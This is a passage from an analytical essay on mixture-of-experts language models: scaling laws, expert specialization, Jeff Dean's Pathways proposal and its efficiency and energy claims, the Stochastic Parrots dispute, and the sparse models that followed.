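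In the Switch experiments, using one expert per token gave the best quality for a given training time. Zoph and colleagues repeated the comparison at about eight times the scale and found that two experts did slightly better. Using two improved their quality measure by 0.004, compared with 0.090 from tripling the size of a dense model.

### Computation or memory

In the review, Fedus and colleagues recommend a sparse model when the amount of computation is fixed and many machines are available, because machines that are already working on different parts of the data can each hold some of the experts. When memory is fixed, as with four GPUs, they recommend a dense model. At two bytes per parameter, ST-MoE-32B needs 538 gigabytes to store its parameters, while a dense model with 32 billion parameters needs 64.

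One way around this is distillation, which Dean helped introduce in 2015. Fedus and colleagues distilled a Switch model with 3.8 billion parameters into a dense one with 223 million, but the dense model kept only about 30 percent of the gain in quality.

The review overstates the case for dense models in saying that sparse ones will always look worse per parameter. In the 2025 experiments that held total parameters and training computation equal, sparse Transformers could outperform dense ones by processing more tokens. The advice to use dense models still holds for someone who has little memory and cannot train for longer.

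### Would the gains run out?

The review left open whether sparsity stops helping in very large models. Clark and colleagues had fitted a formula to 168 models:

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters that each token uses, and E is the number of experts, adjusted because adding experts has less effect when there are very few or very many. Adding experts lowers the loss as long as b + c log N is negative. For the best routing method, b was -0.108 and c was 0.009, so the sum reaches zero when log N is 12, or a trillion parameters. The unrounded coefficients put the cutoff at 937 billion. For the other two methods, it was about 85 billion.

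This is the source of the claim that sparsity stops helping near 900 billion parameters. The figure counts only the parameters used per token, and the total would be far higher. It is also extremely sensitive to c. If c were 0.010 instead of 0.009, the cutoff would be 63 billion, and if c were 0.008, it would be 32 trillion. The largest model in the fit used 1.3 billion parameters per token, about 1/700 of the 900 billion cutoff. Clark and colleagues also trained one sparse model that used 7 billion, and it still clearly beat its dense counterpart.

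The amount of training data is the more serious weakness. Every model in the fit was trained on 130 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 8,700 tokens for each parameter in use and the largest had 100. Part of the decline that Clark and colleagues measured may therefore reflect fewer tokens per parameter rather than model size. A model at the cutoff would have had about one token for every seven parameters. Chinchilla, a dense model from 2022 sized to make the best use of its computing budget, had 20 tokens per parameter.

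Clark and colleagues expected the cutoff to rise with more data, and their small test gave some support for this. Training on four times as many tokens lowered the loss by 0.05 for their smallest dense model and by 0.07 for the version of that model with 512 experts.

### Scaling laws since 2025

Later researchers put training data into the formula. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives the version that Samira Abnar and colleagues published in 2025:

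L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ N^γ) + e

Here N is the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and S the fraction of experts that are inactive. The third term rises with S, an apparent drawback of sparsity, but raising S with N fixed also reduces the number of parameters in use. The computation saved can go into more parameters or more tokens.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the same form to new training runs and worked out the best model for each of five computing budgets. At every budget, greater sparsity raised the best total parameter count, lowered the best number of parameters in use and reduced the loss. Within that range, the benefit of sparsity did not fade. However, the budgets counted only the model's arithmetic, not the time a very sparse model also needs to move data between machines.

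None of these formulas is settled. The 2025 paper also proposes its own, which fit better than Abnar's and Clark's when all of them were refitted to the paper's experiments. That comparison favors the new formula because it was designed around those experiments.

Researchers agree less on how large experts should be. The review favored a few large ones, because the best fine-tuned models of 2022 had no more than 64 per layer. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) instead points to DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 design that performed better with many small experts plus some that every token uses. Splitting experts into smaller ones gives the router more combinations for the same computation. There are 120 ways to choose 2 experts from 16, but about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 from 64 experts a quarter of the size. The same paper warns that most scaling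 studies vary the experts and leave the rest of the network fixed.

*Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that the best division of computation between experts and attention, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different tokens, shifts as models grow. The shift is slower in sparser models.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical answer to how many experts a model should run per token. Running more experts can represent the data more accurately, but it also requires more training data. The number that best balances these effects rises with the amount of data and depends only logarithmically on the total number of experts. A designer could therefore add many experts with little reason to change how many run per token.

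### What the experts specialize in

The patterns researchers have found in how experts specialize are mostly shallower than the division by subject that the word "expert" suggests. Zoph and colleagues followed tokens through the smaller ST-MoE model and found experts that mainly handled punctuation, verbs, proper names or numbers. They selected these examples from among many experts with no clear pattern.

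Specialization also differed between ST-MoE's encoder, which reads the input, and its decoder, which writes the output. In the encoder, the tokens that mark blanks to fill in were concentrated on the equivalent of 3 to 9 of the 32 experts, depending on the layer, while in the decoder they were spread almost evenly over all 32.

In a multilingual version, experts did not specialize by language. One handled both "for" in English and "pour" in French. Load balancing probably explains this. The model balanced tokens across experts within groups of a few sequences, each in one language, so every expert received a share of whatever language was present.

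Experts that process images specialize across a similar range. Fedus and colleagues describe LIMoE, a 2022 model for images and text, in which some experts handled simple textures and others handled plants, eyes or wheels. They caution that such labels may miss subtler patterns. By the time a token reaches an expert, its vector also carries information from the surrounding words, which a list of the words sent to each expert doesn't show.

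## Dean's public case, the energy figures and the models that followed

*The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture and Chip Design* (Dean, 2019) begins with the slowing improvement of general-purpose processors. Their performance had once doubled every 18 months to two years, but the next doubling was now expected to take 20 years. The computation used for a selection of important machine learning results, however, was doubling about every 3.4 months. Most of the paper, which accompanied a keynote talk to chip designers, is about specialized chips, but Dean also sketches a different kind of model at the end.

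The sketch combined sparse expert layers, automated search for network designs, and training on many tasks at once. A single model would handle "thousands or millions of tasks" using components with different structures. Each example would pass through only a few components, new tasks could reuse components from older tasks, and easy examples would take much less computation than hard ones.

In October 2021 Dean presented the idea to the public under the name Pathways in a Google post, *Introducing Pathways*. He criticized most AI models of the time for doing only one task, taking in only one kind of data, and activating the whole network however simple the task. By contrast, he wrote, the brain has close to a hundred billion neurons but uses only a small fraction of them to read a sentence.

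### What the proposal combined

The efficiency claim had the most evidence, since the 2017 experiments had tested it directly. There was less evidence on learning many tasks. Dean noted that researchers had mostly trained models on a few to a few dozen related tasks, usually with one kind of data. A dense model can also share what it learns between tasks, so success at many tasks would not by itself favor sparsity.

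The usual 2017 router assigned the same amount of computation to every token, whether it was a comma or a difficult verb. Dean presented variable computation as a direction to explore and gave no results for it.

The comparison with the brain makes sparse activation plausible, but it does not help a designer decide how many experts to use or how to route among them. In a 2025 talk, Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, Dean called such comparisons "weak biological analogies" but still used one, saying that the part of the brain that knows Shakespeare's poetry is idle when a garbage truck is backing toward us. Trained experts, such as those in ST-MoE, seldom divide their work that way. In Patel's 2025 interview, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer recalled an expert in the first models that received words for cylindrical objects, and Dean recalled one that was good at dates.

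### Where "nine times" came from

In the 2019 paper, Dean reported that the 2017 method gave savings of about 9 times for training and 2.5 times for inference (running a trained model), with a gain of 1 BLEU point. All three figures come from one test of English to French translation on Google's production data. The 2017 paper also has results for public WMT'14 data, where the training savings are much smaller.

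| Test | Dense GNMT, GPU-days | Sparse model, GPU-days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, English to French | 6 × 96 = 576 | 1 × 64 = 64 | 9 |
| WMT'14, English to French | 6 × 96 = 576 | 3 × 64 = 192 | 3 |
| WMT'14, English to French, longer training | 6 × 96 = 576 | 6 × 64 = 384 | 1.5 |
| WMT'14, English to German | 1 × 96 = 96 | 1 × 64 = 64 | 1.5 |

The sparse model had the better translation score in every row. But the models also ran on different GPUs, the dense one on NVIDIA K80s and the sparse one on K40s. Gamers Nexus lists the K80 at 5.6 trillion operations per second and the K40 at 4.29 trillion, at their base speeds. A K80 board holds two GPUs, and it is unclear whether the count of 96 refers to boards or to single GPUs. Adjusting for peak speed changes the ratio of 9 to about 12 if the 96 are boards and to about 6 if they are single GPUs. The public tests then range from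 no saving to a factor of about 4.

The production test did not measure how long each model took to reach the same quality. The sparse model finished with a higher score, so the ninefold figure may understate its advantage. The figure could also be too high, because the dense model may have come close to its final score well before the sixth day. As in the public tests, the two systems also differed in ways other than their experts.

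The inference figure is the ratio of operations per word, 214 million to 85 million. It does not measure speed or energy, or account for storing and moving a much larger set of parameters.

Dean later made a larger claim in the talk published by Sequoia Capital, saying that early work with 2,048 experts had made models "10 to 100x more efficient" in quality per unit of training computation. The 2017 models with 2,048 experts were the translation models, and none of these comparisons shows a gain near 100x. In a February 2026 interview, Dean put the gain from the 2017 work at about tenfold.

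### Counting megawatt-hours

The Pathways post also made a claim about energy. Google named two sparse models, GShard and Switch Transformer, and said they used less than a tenth of the energy to be expected of "similarly sized dense models" while being as accurate. The figures come from Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, with Dean as the last author. They calculated training energy as

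kilowatt-hours = hours × number of processors × average watts per processor × PUE ÷ 1,000

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.10 means that cooling and other overheads add 10 percent. GShard trained for 3.1 days, or about 74 hours, on 1,024 chips that drew 288 watts each, in a data center with a PUE of 1.09. Multiplying these figures gives a training energy of about 24 megawatt-hours (MWh).

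| Model | Type | Parameters (billions) | Share used per token | Training operations (10²¹) | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | dense | 11 | 100% | 40.5 | 86 |
| Meena | dense | 2.6 | 100% | 112 | 232 |
| GShard | sparse | 619 | 0.25% | 13.3 | 24 |
| Switch Transformer | sparse | 1,500 | 0.10% | 82.2 | 179 |
| GPT-3 | dense | 175 | 100% | 314 | 1,287 |

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used 53 times as much energy as GShard but only 7 times as much as Switch Transformer, so only GShard used less than a tenth of GPT-3's energy. Switch Transformer used twice as much energy as T5, the dense model closest to it in design. Meena, a small dense chatbot, used more energy than either sparse model because it was trained for a long time relative to its size.

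Hardware accounts for part of the difference in energy use from GPT-3. The four Google models ran on the company's own TPUs, while GPT-3 ran on NVIDIA V100s, which did less arithmetic per unit of energy in these runs. GShard needed about 24 times fewer operations than GPT-3, and the more efficient chips roughly doubled the energy saving. Switch Transformer needed only 3.8 times fewer operations, and hardware accounts for the rest of its sevenfold energy saving.

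The tasks also differed, since GShard translates and GPT-3 writes general text. No shared test shows that the two are equally accurate, so the ratio of 53 does not measure the energy saved at equal quality.

The comparison with "similarly sized" dense models is even more favorable to the sparse models. A dense model with Switch Transformer's 1.5 trillion parameters would do about 1,000 times as much arithmetic per token. Almost any sparse model that uses well under a tenth of its parameters would pass this test, whether or not its extra parameters were useful. Google had not trained dense models of that size, so it also had not directly checked the claim that the sparse ones were as accurate. The relevant comparison is with the smallest dense model that performs as well. In the earlier Switch experiments, sparse models matched the performance of a small T5 seven times faster, and that of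 a larger T5 2.5 times faster.

### GLaM and GPT-3

GLaM, which Google described in December 2021, was a better comparison because it did the same kind of work as GPT-3. It had 1.2 trillion parameters and used about 97 billion of them per token. Training it on 600 billion tokens took 456 MWh, about a third of the energy used to train GPT-3, and its average scores on 29 language tasks were higher than GPT-3's. After 280 billion tokens and 213 MWh, a sixth of GPT-3's training energy, it scored slightly better than GPT-3.

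Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so operation counts can be used to estimate how much of this saving came from sparsity. At 280 billion tokens, GLaM had used about half as many operations as GPT-3. That accounts for a factor of two, and newer chips and data centers account for most of the remaining factor of three. By 600 billion tokens, GLaM had used slightly more operations than GPT-3, so the energy it still saved came from the hardware. Some of the gain in quality may have come from GLaM's more carefully filtered training text. However, the GLaM team also trained dense models on that text, and the sparse ones did better for the same computation per token.

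Patterson, Dean and others used GLaM as their main example in a 2022 paper, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. They reported that machine learning had stayed between 10 and 15 percent of Google's energy use from 2019 to 2021, with about three-fifths of that going to inference. They predicted that total emissions from training would fall by 2030 if the whole field adopted efficient models, chips and data centers and chose locations with clean power. The prediction covered only training emissions, not all the electricity that AI uses.

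### The critics

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors made the best-known criticism of this growth in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in March 2021. They asked researchers to weigh environmental and financial costs before building ever larger language models. They also argued that the growth was unfair to people in places such as the Maldives and Sudan, who suffer from climate change, because the largest models mostly served speakers of English and a few other widely spoken languages.

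The paper became the center of a dispute at Google in December 2020, when Gebru left the company. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Dean said it had accepted her resignation. In a message to staff, Dean objected that the draft discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later research that had made them much more efficient.

Dean had a good case on one number that Bender and colleagues cited, a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and others that using automated search to design a Transformer had emitted 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide. Patterson and colleagues put the actual emissions at 3.2 tons, 88 times lower. Strubell's team had assumed that the search used full-sized models, when it had used a small substitute task. The mistake was easy to make because the original paper on the search did not make this obvious. The team had also assumed ordinary hardware and an average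 data center.

But the same study estimated GPT-3's training emissions at 552 tons, almost twice the figure it had corrected. Large models had reached the scale that worried the critics, even if the example they cited was wrong. Efficiency also does not determine who benefits and who is harmed.

Greater efficiency also does not necessarily reduce total energy use, because people may respond by building larger models or using them more. Dean has described both responses. In the 2019 paper, he wrote that if a single chip could train a model fast enough, researchers would often want to solve even larger problems. In a 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, he observed that people ask models to do more as the models improve.

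Google reported in 2025, in a study that Dean co-wrote, that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, one thirty-third as much as a year earlier. Yet Google's data centers used about 30.8 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, compared with 12.2 for the whole company in 2019. Patterson and colleagues had earlier cited a finding that data centers worldwide used only 6 percent more energy than in 2010, despite a 550 percent increase in computing capacity. The International Energy Agency has since estimated that their energy use grew about 12 percent a year from 2017 to 2024. These totals include search, video and other services as well as AI, so they do not measure AI's share.

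### From Pathways to PaLM

The name Pathways refers both to Dean's proposed model and to software for training models. Dean said in the talk published by Sequoia Capital that work on the software began in 2018. The software lets a researcher control thousands of chips from a single program, as if they were one machine. Google's largest Gemini models use it on tens of thousands of chips.

PaLM, the first prominent model that Google trained with this software, was dense, meaning that it used all 540 billion of its parameters for every token. It came out in April 2022, six months after the Pathways post, and Dean co-wrote the paper on it. By the same estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it on 780 billion tokens took about eight times as much computation as training GPT-3. One plausible reason for choosing a dense model is that sparse models were still hard to train reliably,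 since Dean's own study of that problem had appeared only two months earlier.

PaLM nevertheless fulfilled part of the 2021 vision. It could answer questions, write code, translate and explain jokes without a separate model for each task. Like GPT-3, it learned these abilities mainly by predicting text, and users chose the task by describing it or giving examples. Dean had expected many tasks to require a model assembled from specialized components, but a wide range of language tasks turned out not to need one.

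In 2022, Andrea Gesmundo and Dean built a system much closer to the original sketch. It began with a pretrained image model and added tasks one at a time. For each new task, it copied an existing model, changed the copy at random (for example, by making a layer trainable or adding a small new one), trained the result and kept the model that scored best. The models shared most of their layers. Earlier tasks kept their own frozen parameters, so learning a new task could not make the system worse at them. One version of the system handled 69 image classification tasks.

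This was evidence that a network could grow without forgetting what it had learned. But every task was of the same general type, and the system chose a path for each task rather than for each input. The work did not show that the method could compete with a large language model.

### Sparse models in production

Gemini came out of Dean's effort to combine Google's competing projects. In the Latent Space interview, Dean recalled writing a one-page memo in which he called it "stupid" to divide computing power and people among separate language and multimodal teams. He proposed a single model that would handle several kinds of data from the start.

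Google later used sparsity in Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, which Dean described to Patel as a mixture-of-experts model. Google's documents for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, describe the same general design. Google has not published the parameter counts, so outsiders cannot calculate how sparse these models are.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually do publish them.

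| Model | Release | Total parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 | 13 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 | 5.1 | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | 397 | 17 | 4.3% |

In the February 2026 interview, Dean described the goal as trillions of parameters with perhaps 1, 5 or 10 percent of them active. The later models in the table have active percentages within that range, and Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters in total.

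These companies' choices are useful evidence that the design helps, because each company was paying for its own computing and had good reason not to waste it. They are weaker evidence of how much it helps, because the developers did not train dense models of matching quality at full scale. The developers also learned from one another, so they did not reach the design independently. Memory use remains a drawback. In IBM's podcast episode *Kimi K2, DeepSeek-R1 vibe check and Google’s data center investments*, Chris Hay warned that running Kimi K2 takes a lot of disk space.

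### What Dean still wants

Dean thinks these models only partly achieve what the 2019 sketch described. He told Patel that the experts in a layer are usually all the same size and that the paths through them merge again almost immediately. He would prefer long, separate branches for subjects such as mathematics, and experts that differ by a factor of 100 or 1,000 in the computation they need. The Pathways software has features that would support such a model, but Google had not yet used some of them.

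Experts of equal size are popular because they suit the hardware. Shazeer explained to Patel that an efficient service processes many users' requests together, so nearly every expert is used at each step. If the experts need about the same amount of computation per token and receive similar numbers of tokens, they finish at about the same time.

Energy use is another reason to process many requests together. Dean told Latent Space that a multiplication takes about 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), while moving a parameter across a chip to the multiplier can take 1,000. With a batch of 256 tokens, a dense model can use the parameter 256 times after moving it, which reduces the energy for movement to about 4 picojoules per multiplication. If a sparse layer has 64 experts and each token goes to 2 of them, the average expert receives only 8 tokens, and moving each parameter takes 125 picojoules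 per multiplication. The sparse layer would need a batch 32 times as large to bring that down to 4. A count of operations doesn't include the energy used to move parameters, which is one reason sparse models suit large services better than a single user making one request at a time.

Models can now vary the computation for each input in another way, by working through a hard problem at length before answering. This gives the problem more passes through the network. Dean said in the talk published by Sequoia Capital that some problems deserve 10,000 times as much computation as others. In his sketch, the router would also send a harder problem through larger components or more of them.

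Dean also wants separate teams to be able to build parts of a model. One team might train a module for Southeast Asian languages, and another a module for the programming language Haskell. Dean told Patel that adding more multilingual data to the shared training mix can currently leave less room for code. Shazeer liked the idea but pointed out that training from scratch lets researchers compare one complete run with another. Dean responded that they could freeze most of the model and test different versions of a single module, which could make experiments cheaper.

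The two parts of this vision are in some tension. In the 2026 interview, Dean told Latent Space that general models will beat specialized ones in most cases, and gave the example of Google replacing separate systems for mathematics competitions with one general Gemini model. But Dean also hoped to attach modules for health, robotics or 200 more languages to a general base. A model could look up some of that knowledge, but Dean thought it should learn some through further training on up to a trillion tokens of specialist data.

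Dean acknowledged to Patel that Google would need evidence that modular development was the right approach. In the talk published by Sequoia Capital, he said the main obstacle was that the current method is "incredibly effective" and therefore hard to replace with something so different.
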